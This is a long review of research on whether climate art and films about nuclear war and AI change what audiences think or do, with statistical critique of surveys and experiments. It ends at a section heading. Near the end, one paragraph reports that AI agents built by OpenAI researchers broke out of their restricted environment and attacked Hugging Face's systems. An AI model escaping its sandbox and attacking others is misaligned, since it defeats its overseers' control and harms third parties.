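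The dystopian group included some of the festival's best-known artists. For *Ice Watch*, Olafur Eliasson and the geologist Minik Rosing left blocks of Greenland ice to melt in the square outside the Panthéon. *Breaking the Surface* was by Michael Pinsky, the British artist who later made Climart's own installation. Visitors found the works in this group the most shocking and felt little kinship with the artists. Sommer and Klöckner concluded that activist art should move away from dystopia and towards solutions.

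### From feelings to policy support

The same survey later produced a rather different message. Klöckner and Sommer (2021), in *Visual art inspired by climate change*, counted 883 responses this time and compared individual visitors instead of works. They proposed a chain of four steps:

1. The work arouses feelings, pleasant or unpleasant.
2. The visitor judges how good the work is.
3. The visitor reflects on what it means and on climate change.
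4. Reflection makes the visitor more supportive of climate policy.

They tested the chain with structural equation modelling, which checks whether people's answers correlate in the pattern that such a chain would produce, and found that they did. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings were both associated with more reflection, and the link was stronger for unpleasant feelings. This seems to conflict with the finding behind the earlier advice against dystopian art, but both can be true. Visitors who felt more anger or sadness than others may have reflected more, even if the dystopian works as a group did not prompt unusual amounts of reflection.

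"Support for climate policy" was measured with a single question, with four possible answers, about how important it was to visitors that policymakers give the climate and environment high priority. This is closer to measuring how important visitors consider the issue than whether they support any particular policy, since someone could want the climate to have the highest priority and still oppose a carbon tax.

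Neither paper can show that the art caused the support, because the researchers questioned each visitor only once, after they had seen the work. Suppose a lifelong environmental campaigner and an office worker on a lunch break both stop at *Ice Watch*. The campaigner will probably feel more, reflect longer and give climate policy a higher priority, even if the ice changes neither person's mind. With a few hundred visitors like these, feeling, reflection and support would rise together and the model would fit. The researchers adjusted for visitors' stated interest in the environment, but not for their politics. They took the order of the steps from theory, and correlations alone can't show whether reflection leads to support or the reverse. Klöckner and Sommer acknowledge that their design doesn't allow conclusions about cause.

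Differences between works accounted for 23% of the variation in visitors' positive feelings and 20% of the variation in their negative feelings. If those feelings led to policy support, visitors to the more moving works should have been more supportive. But support was the only measure in the model that did not vary meaningfully between works. With about 24 people per work, the study could have missed a modest difference, and different works may have attracted different crowds. Still, this is the closest the survey comes to testing whether artworks build policy support through the feelings they arouse, and it gives no sign that the more moving works won more support.

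The two papers also describe the visitors differently. In the first, Sommer and Klöckner argued that the audience was no more interested in the environment than Europeans in general, and that many people had come across the works by chance. In the second, they thought the audience was probably more concerned than the average Parisian, given the venues and the timing. The second view seems more plausible for a festival that coincided with a climate summit. About 70% of the visitors had a university degree, and a third called themselves art lovers.

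### How psychologists came to commission five domes of dirty air

Climart could question visitors to its own installation before they saw the work as well as after. It hired Pinsky and gave him research on what motivates people to protect the environment. *Pollution Pods* (Sommer, Swim and colleagues, 2019) describes how the work came about and reports the results of questionnaires that nearly 1,900 visitors filled in.

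The psychologists wanted a work about climate change, but Pinsky proposed one about air pollution. He lives in London, and had the idea when he travelled to Trondheim to meet the researchers and noticed how fresh the air smelled. The team debated whether to ask him to change it, but let him go ahead. Visitors wouldn't have noticed added greenhouse gases, because people can't smell carbon dioxide or methane. Air pollution and climate change also share many causes, and earlier research suggested that the public connects the two. One experiment had found that arguments about air pollution won more support for rules on power plants than arguments about the climate did.

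Pinsky built five geodesic domes and joined them in a ring. Each recreated the air of one city with harmless substances, and visitors walked through them in a fixed order:

- Trondheim had the cleanest air.
- London smelled of diesel and was slightly foggy.
- New Delhi was hot and humid, with the worst pollution.
- Beijing, in winter, was cold and a little less polluted.
- São Paulo was hot again, with different smells that numbed the senses.

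The walk took five to fifteen minutes. Pinsky wanted visitors to feel what pollution does to the body and to think about where it comes from. The psychologists hoped that starting the walk in or near visitors' own city would also help them see themselves as part of the problem.

| | Trondheim | London |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A public park | Somerset House, an arts venue |
| Time | Three weeks in June and July 2017 | One week in April 2018 |
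| Visitors surveyed | 1,016 | 851 |
| Visitors with a university degree | 46% | 79% |
| Comparison group | 415 people at a folk festival | 380 people in other parts of Somerset House |

Visitors rated two statements about their intention to actively do something to prevent climate change and environmental problems, on a scale from 1 to 7, before entering the domes and again when they came out. On coming out, they also answered a longer list of questions about what they had felt and thought. The comparison groups, who had not seen the domes, filled in one short questionnaire.

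### A real change, but a very small one

The average intention rose from about 5.62 to 5.69 out of 7, the same change as if seven in every hundred visitors had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their answers. Pinsky's choice of subject does not seem to have done any harm, since intentions on climate change rose slightly more than those on pollution.

Sommer and colleagues found that the change was statistically significant, with a *t* of 3.27, but that the effect size was only 0.07. The two figures are closely related. To get *t*, a researcher divides the average change by its standard error, which is roughly how much that average would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The standard error is the spread of people's individual changes divided by the square root of the number of people:

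*t* = average change ÷ (spread of changes ÷ √*n*)

For before-and-after answers, one version of Cohen's *d* is the average change divided by the spread of changes. Rearranging the formula gives:

*d* = *t* ÷ √*n* = 3.27 ÷ √1,779 = 3.27 ÷ 42.2 ≈ 0.08

The paper gives 0.07, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Because 1,779 people answered twice, even a tiny average change can be distinguished from chance. With only 100 people, the same effect would have given a *t* of about 0.8, which is indistinguishable from chance. Dividing by the spread of the answers themselves, which is wider than the spread of changes, gives an even smaller effect of 0.05 or 0.06.

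Sommer and colleagues suggest that visitors' intentions could hardly rise because they were already so strong. Many visitors probably did start at the top of the scale, but the average intention had more room to rise than it appears from their tables. The tables give averages of 2.5 to 2.7 before the visit, on a scale that supposedly ends at 3. But an average of 5.6 out of 7 would be 1.6 on that scale, so it looks as if someone subtracted 3 from the answers instead of 4.

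### Who walked in, and who changed

Before entering the domes, visitors already had an average intention almost 0.3 of a point higher than that of the comparison groups. This gap was about four times the rise that followed inside, and self-selection is the simplest explanation for it.

The researchers offer another explanation. Before visitors gave their first answers, they could see the domes, and an assistant had welcomed them and told them about the simulated pollution. Expecting an environmental artwork may have already strengthened their intentions, in which case the survey missed part of the effect. To test this, researchers could question people around the city before they hear about the domes, and later check which of them visited.

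Sommer and colleagues did not use the comparison groups to test the rise because those groups started lower. Demand effects therefore remain a serious possibility, since visitors answered the same two questions twice in perhaps 15 minutes, with the work's staff close by. A small number of polite answers could have produced the rise of 0.07.

Intentions rose more among visitors whose intentions were weaker to begin with. Part of this difference is a statistical artefact, because people who happen to tick a lower box than usual the first time tend to tick a higher one the next time, whatever happens in between. The result therefore overstates how much more the visit influenced the unconvinced.

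Visitors' thoughts predicted the change in their intentions better than their feelings did. Adding thoughts to the statistical model explained another 14% of the variation in that change, while adding feelings explained another 3%. The best predictor was a sense of personal responsibility for environmental problems. Once the model included thoughts, the only feelings that still predicted a rise were sadness, helplessness and anger. In the model without thoughts, happiness and pride went with a smaller rise, and Sommer and colleagues suspect that some visitors were simply glad to live somewhere with cleaner air than New Delhi. But visitors reported their thoughts, feelings and final intentions on the same form, so some of these links would appear just because some people tend to tick high numbers.

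The park in Trondheim attracted visitors with less education and less experience of art than Somerset House in London did, so an outdoor site seems to reach a wider public. But visitors with less education changed less than those with more, and older visitors changed less than younger ones. None of the factors the researchers tested had a different effect in the two cities.

### Twenty-eight people and a website

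The psychologists also wanted to see what people did afterwards, so in Trondheim they gave all participants, including the comparison group, a code for Ducky, a website that calculates a person's carbon footprint and suggests ways to reduce it. People could log what they did each day, and groups would compete for two weeks to save the most carbon dioxide.

Of the 1,016 visitors, 24 (2.4%) joined, compared with four (1%) of the 415 people in the comparison group. This difference could be due to chance, and 28 people were far too few for the researchers to analyse what anyone did. They dropped the website from the London study. It is therefore unknown whether the domes changed anyone's behaviour.

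These numbers are not a reliable measure of the intention-behaviour gap. The visitors said they fully intended to act, but about one in forty took up the activity the researchers offered. Some of that difference is surely a real gap. But Ducky had no phone app and asked for a daily record, and a person can cycle to work without recording it there. The original question was also very easy to agree with, because it asked only about doing "something" in the future. Recycling a bottle would count, and no researcher could show that a visitor would never do it.

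A better test would invite both people who had seen the work and people who had not to do one specific thing that takes a few minutes. Sommer and colleagues suggest that assistants could have helped visitors log in on the spot. That would have increased participation, but it would also have made it harder for visitors to refuse.

### Follow-ups and newer reviews

Few studies contact people again weeks later, and most that do are about films. In *Influencing pro-environmental behaviors through visual arts*, Gbeve, Francoeur and colleagues (2025) searched for research published between 2001 and May 2024 and found eight studies that met their criteria, including the 2021 ArtCOP21 paper and research on Pollution Pods. They concluded that every art form had some effect on attitudes or awareness, but none directly and significantly changed behaviour. Only the three studies of films included a follow-up.

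One study followed people who saw *The Age of Stupid*, a film set in a world ruined by climate change. The share who felt motivated to do something about climate change rose from 90.2% before the screening to 95.8% after it, but was 90.4% ten to fourteen weeks later. Yet 60% of those who answered the follow-up said they were doing at least one thing because of the film. Both results could be true if a few people acted while they felt more motivated and then kept the habit. But people are poor judges of why they do things, and the study had no comparison group to show how many would have made the same changes anyway.

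In a study of a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, some viewers received help afterwards, such as a fridge magnet, a list of things to do or access to a Facebook group. Six to eight weeks later, they had maintained or slightly increased habits such as recycling and saving energy, while viewers who got no help were doing these things less. Fewer than half of the original viewers answered the follow-up, so the result is uncertain. Still, a magnet is a practical option for organisers because it costs almost nothing compared with a film and reminds people what to do when they have a chance to do it.

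Another of the eight studies shows how intentions can weaken when people are asked to do something specific. Most of the people surveyed said that murals of sea turtles in Baja California Sur, Mexico, had made them more aware of environmental problems. Some said the murals might encourage them to pollute less or to stop eating illegally caught turtles. But none of the adults said they would adopt fishing methods that catch fewer turtles by accident, which would presumably have taken fishers time or money.

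Moula, Natsi and colleagues (2026) are more enthusiastic. In *Climate change communication, adaptation, and mitigation through the arts*, they reviewed 16 studies of festivals, theatre, exhibitions and other projects, and described the arts as a powerful way to make climate science accessible. Some of their most striking results come from a programme in Ireland, where 95% of participants said the events had inspired them to take positive action, 74% planned to change their behaviour or lifestyle, and 55% felt willing to lobby politicians. These participants had chosen to join a climate project, and the review gives no evidence that they later did any of these things. Moula and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies used small, self-selected samples and short-term evaluations.

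Their review also leaves out Pollution Pods, although more than twice as many visitors answered that survey as took part in the largest study the review includes. Klöckner and Sommer found that the link between reflection and support for climate policy at ArtCOP21 was stronger among people with weak environmental attitudes, but the review reports that support itself was stronger in that group. People with strong environmental attitudes were still more supportive. An organiser who relied on the review could conclude that climate art works best on sceptics, which nobody has shown.

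Both reviews map the research on climate art without pooling the results, so neither gives an average effect. An average would probably mean little anyway, because there are so few studies and they measure effects in such different ways.

### A painting against a graph

Experiments can avoid self-selection by deciding what people see. *Art that integrates data visualizations can help bridge the US political divide* (Mahon, 2023), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes an experiment by the university's researcher Nan Li and colleagues. They used Diane Burko's painting *Summer Heat, 2020*, in which maps, wildfires and melting glaciers overlap with a graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The 671 American participants each saw the painting, an edited version of it, or one of two plain graphs of the same data. They then saw the image again as an Instagram post with a caption.

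People who saw the paintings reported more happiness, awe, inspiration and hope than people who saw the graphs, and found the posts just as credible. The usual gap between liberals and conservatives in how personally relevant they find climate change was also narrower after the paintings than after the graphs. This seems promising, but Mahon doesn't say whether conservatives came to see the issue as more relevant or liberals came to see it as less so.

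The effect also depended on asking participants beforehand to reflect on what the image meant and what it made them feel. When the researchers repeated the survey without this instruction, the painting no longer narrowed the gap. The second version is closer to real life, because people scrolling through Instagram get no such instruction. A museum could cheaply prompt visitors to reflect with a question on a wall label or from a guide. The result fits the Paris and Pollution Pods surveys, in which reflection was associated with policy support and with stronger intentions. It is better evidence than either survey because the researchers controlled what people saw and whether they were told to reflect. But it concerns only one painting, and people who think climate change is relevant may still do nothing about it.

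### Is art any worse than the alternatives?

An effect of 0.07 is small, but one-off messages about climate change rarely do much better. In an experiment reported in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers randomly assigned climate sceptics to read one newspaper article on climate change or an unrelated one. The climate articles moved the sceptics by 0.072 standard deviations on an index of beliefs, policy support, action and donations. A walk through five domes of simulated smog may therefore have achieved about as much as reading a single newspaper article. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things in different people. The newspaper experiment also had a proper comparison group and participants who were harder to persuade.

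It is hard to get people to act, whatever the method. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 interventions proposed by experts, none of them a work of art, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best one for policy support, writing a letter to someone in a future generation, raised it by 2.6%. Arousing negative emotions made people 12.1% more willing to share information about the climate. But no intervention got people to do more of an effortful tree-planting task, and several got them to do less. The handful of sign-ups in Trondheim is therefore weak evidence about art in particular.

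*Between Fact and Fabrication* (2022) argues that people wrongly judge artworks by the same criteria as other science communication. In this view, a work lets people try out a way of feeling about the environment, as well as turning data into pictures. That may well be true, and a seven-point scale is unlikely to measure that experience. But Climart commissioned Pollution Pods ultimately to change behaviour, so it is fair to judge that work by whether it did.

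### The carbon cost

Transporting blocks of ice from Greenland to Paris for *Ice Watch* burned fuel, and critics can reasonably ask whether a work that warns about emissions was worth the emissions it caused. Artists can reply that the emissions per viewer are trivial. Suppose that such an installation emits 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 100,000 people see it. That comes to 300 grams each, about as much as a petrol car emits in two kilometres. If the work persuaded one viewer in a hundred to drive 200 kilometres less than they otherwise would have, it would offset its own emissions.

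The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes an effect on behaviour that researchers have not demonstrated for any installation like this. The work certainly causes emissions, and it may not produce the savings. An artist could instead defend the work by its influence on politics, since one changed vote on a climate law could prevent more emissions than shipping the work caused, but that influence is even harder to show.

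It is easier to avoid the problem by using less carbon in the first place. The Paris survey suggests that this need not weaken a work's effect on visitors. *Ice Watch* was grouped with the dystopian works, whose visitors felt the least hope, while a carpet of flowers made from upcycled material was one of the three works that visitors responded to most strongly.

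## Films about nuclear war and AI, and the discussions around them

A film can reach people who would never go to a lecture on nuclear weapons. Campaigners have long tried to increase a film's impact by building publicity beforehand and arranging discussions afterwards. This makes the effects of a successful film hard to study, because people who never watched it may have read about it, argued about it or heard about it from their children.

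### How The Day After became an event

On 20 November 1983 the American television network ABC showed *The Day After*, in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and people in the surrounding towns and farms die of radiation sickness. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who had the idea for the film, called it apolitical and said it would show ordinary Americans what a nuclear war would be like for them. Presenting the film as apolitical was also good business, since advertisers tend to avoid controversy. The film-makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, but they also cut a reference to new American missiles in Europe.

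The director, Nicholas Meyer, was less careful, telling journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar", a reference to the administration's assurances that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Meyer preferred television to the cinema because he did not want "to preach to the converted". He wanted to reach "the guy who's waiting for The Flying Nun to come on", meaning someone who would watch an old sitcom but never buy a ticket for a film about nuclear war.

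Opponents of the arms race began organising around the film in late summer. The main groups wanted a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. They obtained advance copies, sent local activists kits for holding viewing parties, and wrote a manual for members who might be interviewed on television. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the day of the broadcast. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". But the network refused to run one group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

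Conservatives added to the publicity by attacking the film. The evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. The columnist William F. Buckley said he would order one of the activists' "nuclear war prevention kits" and report them for fraud if they didn't send him a missile. Overpeck thinks the row helped draw tens of millions more viewers than anyone had expected.

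ABC also published an eight-page viewers' guide with background on the film and a list of books about nuclear war, according to Education Week (1983). Another organisation sent teachers questions for their classes, first about how the film had made pupils feel and then about arms and defence policy. In its own exercises, ABC asked viewers before the film which book, film or news report had most shaped their views on nuclear war, and afterwards whether they had any practical skills that would help in a crisis. Freeze groups based their viewing guides on ABC's and used them at recruiting events, although ABC was officially neutral.

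Estimates of the film's audience range from just over 80 million people to about 100 million. The ratings counted households, and the film was on in 46% of American homes with a television and 62% of those using one at the time. About 84 million homes had a television, so roughly 39 million tuned in. Two viewers per home would give an audience of 78 million, and two and a half would give 97 million, so much of the disagreement may be about how many people watched in each home.

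As soon as the film ended, ABC's discussion programme *Viewpoint* began with an interview with George Shultz, secretary of state in the Reagan government, which Meyer had wanted to embarrass. Shultz agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and said the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. A panel followed, with Buckley, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the writer Elie Wiesel and three former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, who complained that the film was "simple-minded". The studio audience, some of whom had taken notes, asked questions for the last half-hour.

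Many people had expected panic. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and doctors cleared their schedules for the following day, but the helplines stayed mostly quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a random telephone survey of parents on the night after the broadcast. Children were not very upset overall, though parents may not have noticed all of their distress. Older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that as children grow up, they react less to what a film looks like and more to what it means. News reports tended to lead with distraught viewers even when the reporters had met just as many calm ones, so anyone who judged the film's impact from the headlines would have overestimated it.

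### What the surveys found

For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, both before and after the film. Views on defence and nuclear war hardly changed. The researchers also checked contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups for changes in behaviour, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons. Overpeck reports that ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, mostly supportive, or at most about one for every 80,000 viewers.

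The film did Reagan no harm with the public that night, though he later wrote that it had left him depressed. Before the broadcast, nearly 47% of people declined to say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterward, 58% declined. Crossen and colleagues describe the change as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people back their leader when they feel threatened. That description may be too strong, because fewer people were willing to call either man the more dangerous, but that doesn't mean more people approved of Reagan.

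A household survey by Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, gives a very different impression. They questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found substantial changes. Nuclear war had become more salient to people, who thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They also reported more passive emotions about it and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

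It is odd for people to feel less able to make a difference but more willing to try. Someone can plan to attend a meeting while doubting it will achieve anything, but such plans are probably easy to drop. Crossen and colleagues saw no surge of activity, which suggests a large gap between what people intended and what they did, although national counts could miss people who joined a small local group.

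*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) draws a distinction from research on American high school pupils that may help to explain these mixed effects. Pupils who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those who thought that annihilation was likely and that humanity would not survive were less so. The two attitudes were unrelated, so a film could increase both and push the same audience both towards politics and away from it.

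Schofield and Pavelchak found that many of the changes they measured appeared in both viewers and non-viewers, and concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed to the film's effect. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also questioned the same people before and after the broadcast, thought the surrounding coverage had mattered more than the film.

In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to try to stop nuclear war, because it would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Steyaert and his colleagues questioned 63 undergraduates before and after they saw the film, and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while the non-viewers unexpectedly became more favourable towards nuclear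 warfare.

Steyaert's explanation is that the discussion made non-viewers think more about nuclear war, but less grimly than people who had just seen it on screen. That is possible, but students who skipped the most talked-about broadcast of the year may have differed from the others in many ways, and most other studies of the film found nothing similar. If the result is right, organisers cannot assume that publicity always pushes people in the same direction as the film.

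### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from when each study began. Before the broadcast, Americans had already seen weeks of magazine covers, school notices and arguments about the film. Crossen and colleagues first measured opinions after this publicity had shaped them, so they could detect only changes in the last few hours. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so they would also have captured some of the publicity's effect.

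The researchers also asked about different things. In some polls in 1982, about eight in ten Americans already supported a nuclear freeze, so support had little room to grow. There was more room for change in how often people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it and whether they expected to survive it. A film about the suffering of farmers and doctors in Kansas seems more likely to affect these thoughts and feelings than to change viewers' opinions of arms policy.

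Publicity also complicates the usual advice to have a comparison group. Suppose people rate their worry about nuclear war from 0 to 10. Viewers' ratings rise from 5 to 6, and those of non-viewers, who have read about the film and heard colleagues discuss it, rise from 5 to 5.8. The difference between the two increases is only 0.2 of a point. That is the better estimate of what watching the film adds, but an organiser may be more interested in the effect of the whole event, which could be close to a point.

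The film's effect could also be much smaller, because other news may have worried everyone. Three weeks before the broadcast, Sagan had written in *Parade*, a widely read Sunday magazine, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. No American had escaped both the film's publicity and the other news, so there was no comparison group.

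Polls over a longer period suggest that any effect on people's expectations was small or brief. Powell finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was close peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. That decline could have hidden a small rise caused by the film, but a lasting shock to tens of millions of people should have shown up in the polls.

Watching a film can affect attitudes more than the coverage of it does. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a miniseries about life under Soviet occupation. Researchers found that the publicity affected only a few attitudes, while watching the series moved a wider range of them in a conservative direction, among viewers of all political leanings. Watching *The Day After* added little to hearing about it, perhaps because most people already believed its message that nuclear war would be terrible.

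### Oppenheimer in Italy

Self-selection also makes it hard to measure a film's effect on its audience. The American researcher Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the 2004 climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* were more worried about global warming than people who had not, but they may have been more worried before seeing it. Mulligan and Habel avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to watch a film about abortion, and found that it increased support for legal abortion. However, students watching a film for a study are quite different from an ordinary cinema audience.

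In a recent study in Italy, researchers tried to solve the problem with statistics. They studied Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bombs. The film earned almost a billion dollars worldwide. Arms control groups hoped it would revive public pressure for treaties, and disarmament campaigners hoped it would win new supporters for abolishing nuclear weapons. Italy was a good place to test these hopes because it is believed to host American nuclear weapons, and Italians have argued for years about whether to keep them.

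The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,003 Italians aged 18 to 64 in April 2023, before the film's release, and a separate sample of 1,095 in September, after it. In September, 214 people said they had seen the film, 674 had not but planned to, and 207 had no plans to see it. Viewers were 38 years old on average, compared with 45 for those who planned to see it and 47 for those with no plans to. Just over half of the viewers were highly educated, compared with 39% and 27% of the other two groups respectively, and viewers were more likely to be men. A simple comparison of viewers with everyone else would therefore confuse the film's effect with those of age, sex and education.

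The researchers used three methods to separate them:

- **Weighting.** They estimated from each person's age, education, politics and other traits how likely that person was to have seen the film. They then gave more weight to non-viewers who looked like typical viewers, because these people give the best idea of what viewers would have thought without the film.
- **Matching.** They compared viewers with non-viewers who had been about equally likely to see the film.
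- **Change over time.** They predicted which people in the April sample would later see the film. They then compared the change from these likely viewers in April to actual viewers in September with the change among everyone else.

The last method uses the same subtraction as the example of the peace group's talk, where attendance was random. Because film viewing was not random, the researchers had to assume that viewers and non-viewers would have changed by the same amount without the film.

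| Subject | What people were asked about | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Negotiations to limit nuclear weapons | A rise of 4–8% on the seven-point scale |
| Withdrawal | Removing the American weapons from Italy unconditionally | Slightly less support, but not reliably |
| Proliferation | An Italian bomb, or more American weapons in Italy | No consistent change |
| Use | Using nuclear weapons first, or in retaliation | No consistent change |

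Support for arms control rose by roughly a quarter to half a point. This is consistent with the film, which shows the bomb as terrible but doesn't clearly argue that countries should give it up. A viewer can leave wanting talks with Russia and still want American weapons to stay in Italy until the talks succeed. The arms control groups therefore seem to have got a little of what they hoped for, but the researchers detected no gain for the abolition campaigners.

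Even the one positive result, increased support for arms control, is shaky. The researchers ran 180 versions of the arms control analysis, each with different technical choices. Watching the film never significantly reduced support, but in the comparison over time it significantly increased support in only 51 of 90 versions. An overlooked difference between viewers and non-viewers, such as an interest in history, might also cancel the result. The researchers calculated that in most versions such a difference would need to explain only about 2–6% of the remaining variation, both in who saw the film and in what people thought about arms control.

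As a check, the researchers then compared two groups who had not seen the film, those who planned to see it and those who did not. The film had affected neither group, so their views should have been similar after adjusting for their traits. But about 35% of the versions of this comparison showed a significant difference on arms control, and about 30% showed one on proliferation. Either the adjustments had failed to make the groups comparable, or people who were looking forward to the film had already absorbed some of the coverage. The researchers consider the second explanation quite plausible because of what happened in 1983. If it is right, comparing viewers with people who planned to see the film would understate the effect of the event as a whole.

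The sample also looks a little strange. *Oppenheimer* earned just over $30 million in Italy. At about $8 a ticket, that is fewer than four million tickets, enough for about a tenth of Italians aged 18 to 64, but nearly twice that share of the September sample said they had seen the film. The survey may have attracted keen cinema-goers, or some people may have falsely claimed to have seen a widely discussed film. Another 62% said they still planned to see it, weeks after most of its tickets had been sold. Many of them were surely just being agreeable, so those who planned to see it were probably much closer to the general public than to the film's real audience.

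### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is the most prominent attempt so far to present the dangers of AI to a mass audience. It opened at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026. Tristan Harris, who appears in the film, has compared it to *The Day After*, according to Netflix Junkie's *The Next 'Social Dilemma'?* (2026). Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns against the harmful effects of technology.

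The film follows Roher as he prepares to become a father and asks people who work on AI whether this is a good time to have a child. The team spoke to about 140 experts, and Roher interviewed more than 40 of them, according to Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. The film first presents researchers who fear human extinction, and their views horrify Roher. He then looks for reasons to be hopeful and hears them from optimists. The film next turns to critics more concerned with present harms, such as faked videos and inequality, and to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It ends by asking viewers to contact their representatives and press for international agreement.

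The preparations for *The AI Doc* were much like those of 1983. The distributor, Focus Features, advertised it as a film about "the most urgent challenge facing humanity today". The Center for Humane Technology's page for the film offers a discussion guide, a report on the laws and design standards the group wants, and a link to join a campaign called the Human Movement. When the film reached Netflix in September, the group asked supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) to share the film with five people and host a screening.

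Few people saw the film in cinemas. It opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and had taken $1,271,825 after two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people, about a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend. Meyer's worry about preaching to the converted applies here, since a person has to be fairly interested in AI to pay to see a documentary about it.

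Streaming should have reached more people, but there seem to be no public figures for how many. The Center for Humane Technology wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film conveniently, but that estimate covers everyone with access, not only those who watched. Streaming also makes it harder to repeat the experience of 1983, when most homes with a television on were watching the same program and people could assume their colleagues had seen it too.

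In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris described AI development as an arms race and argued that it will change once the people in it are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to each other. He hopes such a film can help bring about that change. To do so, the film would have to frighten the leaders of companies and governments, or enough voters that leaders had to respond. Roher told the same programme that he was still "really scared" after making the film.

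### Praise and anger from unexpected places

People on opposite sides of the argument about AI liked the film. In *Movie Review*, a very favourable review, thezvi, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, reports that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended it. Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of developing AI as fast as possible, reportedly found it fairly balanced. According to thezvi, each side got what it most wanted, which was a fair hearing for the arguments of people who worry about extinction and a chance for the optimists to present an inspiring future.

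This differs from the reception of *The Day After*. Overpeck describes two families that a television news programme followed in 1983, one that supported the freeze and one that supported deterrence. Both thought the film opposed deterrence, but they disagreed about whether that was good. The two camps seem to agree that *The AI Doc* is good while drawing opposite conclusions from it. Such balance helps a film get watched and recommended, but may also let viewers keep the opinion they came with.

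The angriest criticism of Roher's film came from the linguist Emily Bender, who appears in it. She had agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) calls the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". Muldowney and Bender think that people who predict AI will destroy the world and people who predict it will save the world both exaggerate what AI can do. They much prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, another 2026 documentary, which covers the history behind AI. Given AI's abilities at the end of 2026, the charge of exaggeration is hard to sustain, but a film that is right about the technology can still neglect the people it is already harming.

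Reviewers for general audiences were between these positions. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* praised the film for trying to raise awareness and start conversations more than to draw conclusions. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* recommended it for people who sometimes use a chatbot and don't know why the technology is controversial, but called for more scrutiny of the industry and more time for critics such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru.

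None of this shows how *The AI Doc* affected ordinary viewers. Researchers have tested short videos about AI in experiments, but nobody seems to have published an audience study of the film. Reviewers are a poor substitute because most have followed the subject for years. At the Harvard book talk, the people who had heard little about AI risk changed their estimates most, and such people rarely write reviews.

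### Thrillers and quick documentaries

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a Netflix thriller, follows American officials who have less than twenty minutes to respond to a single nuclear missile of unknown origin. The Pentagon disputed its portrayal of American missile defences, which probably helped the film, as Falwell and Buckley helped *The Day After*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says in *End Credits* (2026), an invitation to an online event, that the film "caused dinner table debates around the world". It may well have done, but there seems to be no published study of whether it changed what viewers think or do about nuclear weapons.

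Netflix has also begun to make documentaries about AI within months of the events they describe. In July 2026, AI agents created by OpenAI researchers broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,000 actions on its systems in two days. By 12 October, Netflix had made a 27-minute film about the attack, *AI Gone Wild*, according to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026). The interviewees include Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and a researcher who investigated the attack.

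Releasing a film quickly is valuable because people are still talking about the event, and a real attack is easier to picture than a hypothetical one. But Delangue then complained that the film distorted what had happened and that its makers wanted to scare people, according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026). He runs a company that depends on public trust in AI, so he has reason to prefer a calmer version. His complaint still matters more than a hostile review would, because he was the victim of the attack and the film relies on his testimony. Like Bender, he had no control over how the film-makers used his interview, and organisations take the same risk when their experts appear in documentaries.

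### When experts speak after the film

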